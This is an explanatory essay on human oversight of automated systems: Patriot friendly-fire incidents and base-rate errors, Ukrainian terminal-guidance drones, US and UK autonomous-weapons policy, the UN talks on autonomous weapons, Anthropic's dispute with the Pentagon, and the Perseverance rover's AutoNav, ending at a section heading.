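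The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But according to the investigation report, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", which fits Hawley's account better. If he is right, the new precaution was dangerous because it meant that making a launcher ready had the same effect as firing it.

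An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted and that the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### Four thousand friends for every enemy

Better crews would still have faced far more friendly flights than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, reported that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. It gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1.

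Suppose a classifier recognises every enemy missile and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of friendly aircraft. Among 4,000 friends and one enemy, it raises four false alarms and one true one. With *E* enemies and *F* friends, the share of alarms that are true is

$$P(\text{enemy} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{sE}{sE + fF}$$

where *s* is the proportion of enemies the classifier catches and *f* the proportion of friends it wrongly flags. The table assumes that it catches every enemy.

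| Friends | Enemies | Friends wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.4 | 1 | 71% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.0028% | 0.11 | 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 20 | 99.9% |

If a classifier mistakes one friend in a thousand for an enemy, its alarms are almost always right during a heavy raid, but four out of five are false when enemies are rare. The Defense Science Board similarly argued that the Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq.

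The error rate per sortie in the real campaign was much lower than 0.1 per cent. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But US batteries made only 11 engagements, and two of those (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft.

An independent second check can greatly improve these odds. If one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer an IFF query, checking for a reply cuts the four false alarms to 0.2, and 83 per cent of the remaining alarms are true. But the Board found that Mode 4 performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The check was also not independent in the Tornado's case. The computer had already treated the missing reply as evidence of a missile, so the crew learned nothing new from it.

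### Automation bias

A crew that knew these odds would look for other evidence before believing an alarm, but Patriot crews mostly trusted the computer. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls this *automation bias*, unwarranted reliance on automation that makes people monitor it less carefully and accept its recommendations without thinking.

The crews had learned this trust from the Army. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not cover this in the crews' training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had atrophied. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in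 key positions. Its board of inquiry judged the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Even a well-trained crew struggles to supervise a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, an operator has to work out what is happening, find evidence the computer has not already used, and act on it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no such evidence. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had authority over the launchers but misunderstood what his order would do. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the official procedure.

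Sources agree less on the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over firing. According to *Machine Failing*, even experienced operators probably could not have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. It puts more blame on how the Army bought the system. Contractors designed the software, and soldiers tried it only at the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. Hawley also thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, but he still favours automation against missile attacks too large for people to handle.

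After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to request permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications but did not lengthen their training much. In subsequent tests of Patriot software, similar mistakes still occurred when events did not go as planned.

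Mistaken engagements also happen when people make more of the decision. The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, about four minutes after it appeared on radar. *Machine Failing* describes evidence that the ship's computer had reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing, which may explain why crew members thought the airliner was descending. More recently, the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets in the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. The inquiry found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it (Marine Corps Times, 2025). In all these cases, a reliable second source of information would probably have helped more than another person with a veto.

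### Drones that finish the approach alone

Patriot operators have a connection to their weapon, but in Ukraine, Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot before the drone reaches its target. On-board software can then complete the final approach. According to a Business Insider report relayed in УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a person chooses a target and marks it for the software, which keeps following it if the link fails.

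Engineers call this terminal guidance. A person has already chosen the target, and the software only has to keep tracking it, though it may still switch to a similar vehicle nearby. In target selection, the software itself decides what to attack.

The base-rate problem also affects software that selects targets. Suppose a drone searches a road with 500 civilian vehicles and five military lorries, and its software recognises every lorry but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles. It flags ten vehicles, and five of them are civilian. Real error rates could be lower or much higher, depending on the light, the camera and how closely military lorries resemble civilian ones.

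Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all the systems in the field still have a human in the loop to a large extent. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

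Published descriptions of the Hornet, a US-developed attack drone, differ on how much it does autonomously. Zhluktenko gave it as an example of a drone that locks on to a target and finishes the attack if its operator loses control. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026), from a journalist's newsletter, describes Hornets that "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks far behind the front. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, describes the Hornet's detection, tracking and engagement of targets as autonomous. The Hornet may have several modes, or the writers may mean different things by "autonomous".

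The June 2025 attack on Russian air bases is another borderline case. Ukraine said that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal, and that their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected their targets. People had planned the route, but by Ukraine's account software made the final identification.

Even with a working link, a pilot may not choose targets carefully. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* quotes a speaker who praised AI for spotting and marking targets that a pilot might not be able to see. A pilot who approves a marked square without recognising what is inside it is in much the same position as a Patriot crew looking at a symbol.

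### Reported use and success

Trench Art reports that terminal guidance spread widely on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russian attack drones since November. An unnamed defence source told Janes in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance.

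Outsiders can confirm far less. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that analysts assessed 130 strikes by drones of this range on Russian logistics vehicles in May. The figure of 10,000 averages more than 3,000 Hornets a month. These two figures can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because they cover different months and types of target, and analysts can count only the strikes they have evidence of. The gap between them does show how much of the information about the campaign depends on claims by people fighting in it.

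Claims about accuracy have the same weakness. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who said that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent. Even perfect guidance could only double or roughly triple that rate, so any larger claimed improvement must be measured from a lower baseline, such as the hit rate under heavy jamming. Officials want support for the programme, manufacturers want orders, and units are more likely to publish videos of hits than of misses.

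Pilots disagree about how well AI targeting works. One told Reuters that his crew "simply could not" have hit an apparent Russian tank without the extra guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). Another, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly. Both could be right, since a parked tank is much easier to follow than a vehicle moving over rough ground. No independent group appears to have published a fair comparison, which would require flying similar drones against similar targets under the same jamming, with and without the software, and counting every launch.

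### Recall, updates and records

Terminal guidance could reduce accidental harm as well as help Ukraine hit more targets. Without it, an armed drone that loses contact with its pilot may come down on a house or a road. If guidance software holds its lock, the drone still hits the object the pilot marked. This helps only if the pilot marked the right object. The Patriot missile that destroyed the Tornado hit its target, but the aircraft had been misidentified.

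The pilot also loses the chance to change her mind. If the link fails 300 metres from the target and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, she cannot stop it during the last ten seconds. In that time, a civilian car could pull up beside the target, or soldiers could come out with their hands raised. A drone that searches an area by itself for half an hour leaves far more time for the situation to change. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a long independent flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

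Software updates add another risk because each new version can introduce new errors, yet developers have good reason to update quickly as Russian jamming and camouflage change. By the formula used for driverless miles, a developer would need about 300 recorded attacks, none of them on the wrong object, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a version attacks the wrong object less than 1 per cent of the time. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* reports that some companies also sell guidance equipment that fits many kinds of drone. Test results from one drone may not hold for another with a different camera or handling.

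Delaying software updates can also kill people. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software had lost timing precision after running for too long. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists already had a patch but had not made it a priority. A Ukrainian unit might lose soldiers while it waited months for perfect evidence about an update. A reasonable compromise would be to release tracking improvements quickly and require much more testing of any update that lets the software choose targets.

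Without records, however, developers may never learn that an update has gone wrong. The RAF inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. An attack drone usually destroys itself, and if jamming cuts its video, its pilot may not see what it hit, so evidence is scarcest for the attacks in which the software acted alone. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. That uncertainty will matter for any rules from the UN talks on autonomous weapons. At a minimum, a unit could save the image in which the pilot marked the target, along with the time and the software version, before the drone loses contact. An investigator could then check which target the pilot chose, but might still not know what the drone hit.

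## US weapons policy and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

US policy is meant to produce evidence about a weapon before soldiers receive it, whereas a drone's records can show what went wrong only after it has attacked. The main text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It sets out what the armed forces must demonstrate, and to whom, before they build or use autonomous weapons. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the revision, US policy neither bans these weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

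### Which weapons the directive covers

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if a supervisor can override it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer to the target, as long as a person decides what to attack. A Ukrainian drone that loses its radio link and then follows a vehicle its operator had marked would be semi-autonomous.

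A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. An operator who sends a drone against six tanks beside a bridge has selected the targets. If she tells it to destroy any tank of that model, the software selects them. Some weapons can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how they are used. A homing missile that finds its target after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on.

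The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed platforms. It therefore excludes an unarmed drone that finds targets for an artillery crew, although a software error in that drone could be as deadly as one in an armed drone.

Under the directive, designers must ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate. The vagueness is defensible, because a sailor who switches on a gun against incoming missiles can make most of the important judgments in advance, and having to approve every shot would make the gun useless. But without a definition, an office that wants a weapon can call almost any level appropriate. The directive also has a requirement that is easier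 to test, which is that a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the operator's intentions, or else stop or request new instructions.

### What the Pentagon must show first

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through hardware and software verification and validation, then realistic tests. Engineers use developmental tests to find out whether the design works. In operational tests, military users try the weapon in conditions close to combat. The tests must include an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour.

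Changes to the software after the first operational tests require more testing. The amount depends partly on whether they alter the weapon's operating states or how it moves between them. For example, an update that lets a drone go from searching to attacking without waiting for approval may require a new operational test of the whole system. An update that improves its image recognition might need only a check that the critical safety features still work. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change to how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and a similar change in a weapon could pass the lighter check.

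The directive calls for unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still achieves its mission, but it sets no maximum error rate. It states that reducing these engagements does not mean minimising risk by never attacking. It assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that there is an adequate test plan and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The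 three officials must then verify that tests have demonstrated the weapon's performance, that crews have adequate training, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves and that there is a plan to monitor it in service.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
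- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing, training and a legal review. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably qualify for an exemption, even though Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. The Pentagon's decades of experience with such systems are a fair reason to treat them differently from a new kind of drone. But that experience includes software misclassifications that the Army knew about and did not train its crews to expect, so it is a weak substitute for the review that exempt weapons skip.

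The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cancel the duties to test the weapon and check its legality. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticises the lack of transparency about the waiver's use.

### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts vehicles

A gun that protects a crewed warship might face a missile that skims the sea at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds. If the gun's range is 1.5 kilometres, it has only the last 5 seconds to hit the missile. In automatic mode, the gun's software chooses what to shoot and when, so the gun is an autonomous weapon. But a sailor supervises it, it targets equipment, and it defends a crewed ship against sudden attack. It is therefore exempt from the senior review, although the navy must document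 why.

The exemption requires that the sailor be able to stop the gun before it does unacceptable damage. If the gun fires 50 rounds a second and she needs two seconds to recognise that its target is a friendly helicopter, it will have fired 100 rounds before she does. She has to act earlier, for example by keeping the gun out of automatic mode while the helicopter is nearby, so testers need to examine the crew's procedures as well as the gun's aim.

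An armed drone that searches a 10-kilometre square for half an hour and attacks any military lorry it finds would be autonomous. Its operator has specified a type of vehicle, which does not count as a specific target group. No exemption would apply, because the drone is not defending anything.

| | Ship's gun | Vehicle-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator decides | When to switch on automatic mode | The area, the time limit and the type of vehicle |
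| What the software decides | Which approaching object to shoot | Which vehicle to attack |
| Senior review | Exempt | Before development and again before fielding |
| Testing, training and legal review | Necessary | Necessary |
| A change that would alter the result | Using the gun to attack people | Removing the autonomous mode, so that an operator must select each vehicle or convoy |

At the first review, the officials would have to ask what the drone does when its half-hour ends or wind carries it out of its square. If an enemy has jammed the radio, the drone cannot receive instructions, so it must end the attack by itself. The officials would also have to consider civilian traffic, because where military lorries are rare, even a low error rate can mean that half the drone's targets are civilian. The directive does not specify whether that is acceptable, though a lawyer would very probably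 object.

If the officials approve the drone for open desert and the army later wants to use it near a town, the different surroundings would probably take it outside the original approval and require both reviews again. Somebody has to judge whether the algorithm "substantially" differs if its makers only retrain the software on more pictures of the same lorries. A developer that hopes to update its software overnight has a strong interest in the change being judged insubstantial.

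### Article 36 and Britain's JSP 936

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

Article 36 leaves the procedure to each government and does not require it to publish the result. It also predates weapons whose behaviour comes from training. A lawyer can learn most of what she needs about a new bullet from its design and some firing tests. For the drone, she needs to know how often it mistakes a bus for a lorry, in what light, and what it does if people are standing nearby. Her conclusion can therefore be no more reliable than the engineers' evidence. She might find the drone lawful in empty desert but unlawful in a town, so her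 approval would need limits much like a driverless car's operational design domain.

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, is the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on military AI. It covers AI across the armed forces, including software that only recommends targets to a commander, whereas the US directive concentrates on the weapon. It also makes senior officials responsible for AI in their own part of the ministry. British military safety practice uses safety cases, so engineers must link their evidence in an argument that a reviewer can challenge. American reviewers work through a checklist, which makes omissions easier to spot but does less to expose weak reasoning. Britain's requirement for "context-appropriate" human involvement is about as vague as the American one.

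### The user, the secrets and the enemy

The three officials who approve an American weapon belong to the department that wants to use it, whereas EASA does not operate the airliners it certifies. British ministers and officials are in the same position as the American ones. Internal approval has some advantages, because the armed forces understand combat and suffer the consequences if a useful weapon arrives late. But nobody in the process represents the civilians whom the weapon might hit by mistake. EU law does not add an outside check, because the AI Act excludes purely military systems.

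The Pentagon has a partial check in the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The office is separate from the individual armed services, approves operational test plans for major programmes and judges whether the results are good enough. It is the closest thing in the process to a civil regulator, although it still reports within the Pentagon.

Little is publicly known about how the senior review works in practice, including whether officials have ever rejected a weapon. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023), which inferred that either no weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

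Some of this secrecy is necessary. If the Pentagon published the conditions in which a drone fails to recognise lorries, an enemy would create those conditions. But it also prevents checks like IIHS's recount of Waymo's crashes from federal reports. A reasonable alternative is to give full access to the evidence to people who have security clearances and no stake in the weapon, which makes the test office's independence especially important.

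Test results also go out of date because the enemy adapts. An army will look for ways to defeat a drone's sensors, whereas the weather does not change in order to defeat a car's. Suppose that in tests on a road with five military lorries and 500 civilian vehicles, the drone flags all five military lorries and one civilian vehicle, so five of its six targets are correct. The enemy then moves its supplies into five ordinary civilian lorries. The developers retrain the drone to find them, and it now also flags 20 of the other civilian vehicles. Only a fifth of its targets are correct, even though the new software finds the supply lorries as intended. The directive rightly requires tests against an adaptive adversary, but testers have to guess what the adversary will do and may not think of the most damaging countermeasure.

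### Faster approvals in 2026

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to the rules.

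Pentagon officials revised the doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that AI will move towards starting actions while people monitor them, and that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require either.

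Approval of weapons that shoot down drones is also becoming quicker. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September calls for legal reviews within 10 days of lawyers receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can give interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. Hegseth issued a new version in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

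Delay can kill people, as it did at Dhahran in 1991, when a Patriot battery was still waiting for a software patch. Accepting another service's test results also saves effort if the conditions match. But a ship's gun that has passed tests against small drones at sea may behave differently beside a busy airport, and a reviewer with 10 days will have little time to check whether it does.

The Pentagon asked Congress to cut the operational test office's budget by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Some testing may move elsewhere. The president's memorandum calls for standard methods for testing national-security AI and for plans that include an AI test range. A Senate proposal would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks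 to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth has separately ordered preparations for an autonomous-warfare command by October 2027. A specialised command would probably run more realistic tests than a general office, but it would be judging weapons it also wanted to use.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anybody would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The projects were not all weapons, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon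 division that teaches people how to apply the principles was allowed to hire 10 staff in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the senior review into law. Liang reports that it would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would create a central record of failures and near misses. Investigators could use these records to look for the same fault in several weapons. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate provisions may not become law.

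### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted contract terms that would let it use Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from defence work. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

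A developer's warning about its own product deserves some weight. Anthropic knows a lot about how its models fail, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. But the public accounts of the dispute include no error rate for choosing targets, and a company can have ethical or reputational reasons for refusing. The warning is also weak evidence about other kinds of software. A small program that tracks one marked lorry has a much narrower job than a general language model, and testers can check it more thoroughly.

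The Pentagon was worried about the opposite failure, a model that refuses to act. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 to uphold one of the designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had prevented the model from carrying out some government requests. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge argued that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds in safety limits. In August, a California judge had ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case about broader restrictions.

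Directive 3000.09 treats both wrong attacks and unexpected refusals as failures, but their consequences differ between weapons. If the ship's gun does not fire at a missile, sailors may die within seconds. If the hunting drone does not attack a lorry, the army usually loses one opportunity. A good rule for the drone would therefore accept many refusals to prevent one wrong attack, but the same rule could be disastrous on the ship. A contract that permits or forbids all lawful uses together cannot set different rules for the two weapons.

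The court decided whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, not whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. The president's June memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without government approval. This protects crews from losing a system during a battle, but a developer who discovers a dangerous fault must get approval before switching the model off.

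### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A government can rewrite its directive in months, which is one reason other countries want a treaty. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations on binding rules at the members' previous review conference, in 2021. The United States instead proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support.

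The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. An expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed on "develop".

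The agreement creates no new restrictions. It is more definite than the 2021 mandate, which provided only for 10 days of discussion in 2022, but it falls short of the binding treaty that the UN Secretary-General wanted by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

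The United States opposed a binding agreement. The best argument for its position is that the law of war already applies to these weapons, and that a treaty would restrain only the countries that obey it. The president's memorandum claims that AI can make attacks more precise and that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. A ban could therefore increase civilian deaths if it kept a more accurate weapon out of use. Supporting this argument requires evidence that the weapon is more accurate in war, and the Pentagon keeps most such evidence secret.

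Russia, which also opposed binding rules, has long argued in these talks that existing law is sufficient. One good argument for this position is that countries still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and a ban with unclear boundaries could cover defensive guns that many navies have used for decades. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds similar disagreement over the term in the United States. But the expert group has agreed on elements for an instrument, which makes it harder to argue that the subject is too confused for negotiations.

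Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The convention's history supports their proposal. Governments wrote its protocol on mines because they saw a need for specific rules, even though general law already required armies to spare civilians. A treaty would also be harder to weaken than a national policy, which one administration can replace.

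The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its best argument is that a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, and may not know enough to do so. A commander who launches the hunting drone without knowing which lorry it will attack cannot tell whether the lorry will be on an empty road or outside a school. Tight limits on area and time reduce this problem, and strict enough ones could remove most of it.

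Campaigners put more emphasis on acting quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. They also object that consensus lets a few countries delay everyone else. Human Rights Watch has suggested leaving the convention and writing a separate treaty, as governments did for antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. This would probably be quicker, but the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties and would be unlikely to join this one.

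The ICRC's proposal and the US directive overlap more than the diplomatic dispute suggests. The gun that shoots at missiles could be lawful under the ICRC's proposal, with restrictions, and the directive exempts it from the Pentagon's senior review partly because it targets equipment. The hunting drone is harder to classify. It looks for lorries, which have drivers, so negotiators would have to decide whether it directly targets people. They would also have to decide how predictable it must be, and countries have not yet agreed on a test for that.

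Inspectors would have trouble enforcing any such rule. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that attacks by itself, and a software update could turn one into the other. Inspectors would need access to the software or to secure records of who approved each attack, and armies guard both closely. The expert group has until 2028 to agree on rules by consensus, so either the United States or Russia will still be able to block them.

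## A Mars rover that drives without waiting for Earth

Nobody is close enough to NASA's Perseverance rover to be hurt by it or to repair it. It landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021. By 11 October 2026 it had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody can steer the rover in real time, and its own software assessed the ground ahead for most of that distance.

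### A day's drive

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) typically send the rover its commands once per sol, or Martian day. For a long drive, they draw a series of waypoints on orbital images and mark zones the rover must stay inside or avoid. Software called AutoNav then finds a route between the waypoints, and the engineers see the result only afterwards.

McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, describe a cycle that AutoNav repeats about every metre:

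1. Two cameras on the mast photograph the ground from slightly different positions.
2. A co-processor matches the two pictures. Nearby objects shift more between them than distant ones do, which gives the distance to each point. The co-processor also compares successive pictures to measure how far the rover has really moved, because its wheels slip.
3. The main computer adds the new measurements to a height map of the surroundings.
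4. It evaluates possible paths until it finds one that is safe and makes progress.
5. Just before the rover sets off, it checks that path again using the latest estimate of the rover's position.

If no path passes, the drive ends and people decide how to continue.

The safety check in the fourth step takes a lot of computing. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and del Sesto, 2020) explains that AutoNav therefore ranks the candidate paths first and checks only the most promising ones. Software on earlier rovers treated the vehicle as a disc and kept the whole disc clear of rocks, so those rovers could never straddle a rock that would have fitted under the belly. Perseverance's check, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), finds the highest and lowest ground that each wheel might touch and works out the worst position the body could end up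 in.

A simplified rover with one front and one rear wheel shows the idea. If its belly is midway between the wheels and *b* above them on flat ground, the smallest possible clearance is

$$c_{\min} = b + \frac{f_{\min} + r_{\min}}{2} - h_{\max}$$

where *f* and *r* are the ground heights under the front and rear wheels and *h* is the height of the ground under the belly. Suppose the belly is 60 centimetres up and a 33-centimetre rock lies beneath it. On flat ground the rover clears the rock by 27 centimetres. If there is a 10-centimetre hollow near the front wheel, ACE assumes that the wheel will drop into it, which lowers the belly by 5 centimetres and leaves 22. With a limit of 25 centimetres, AutoNav rejects the path, even though the wheel might have rolled past the hollow. The real check covers six wheels and also sets limits on tilt, suspension angles and how far a wheel could drop.

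All this runs on a 133-megahertz processor that spends about half its time on housekeeping. Curiosity, an older rover with a similar processor, has to stop while it takes and analyses pictures, and covers only 11.3 metres an hour when it both avoids hazards and measures its slip. Perseverance, which has the co-processor, calculates while it drives. Because it keeps moving, the newest measurements in its map come from pictures it took two steps earlier, and it must predict where the current step will end. AutoNav allows for this uncertainty by enlarging the patch of ground that each wheel might touch.

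Perseverance's top speed is 4.2 centimetres a second, so it needs about 24 seconds to drive a metre at full speed. By September 2024, it had averaged 92 metres an hour in its fully autonomous mode (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, 2025). Its longest drive in one sol, 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025, took about 4 hours and 24 minutes (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record*, 2025).

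Verma and colleagues report that Perseverance had covered 75 per cent of its distance in the mode that steers around hazards, far more than the roughly 5 per cent that Universe Today gives for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The commonly cited figure of about 90 per cent autonomous driving counts every mode in which the rover maps the terrain. It includes another 15 per cent of the distance, for which Perseverance built a map but did not use it to judge the path ahead.

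### Evidence from one vehicle

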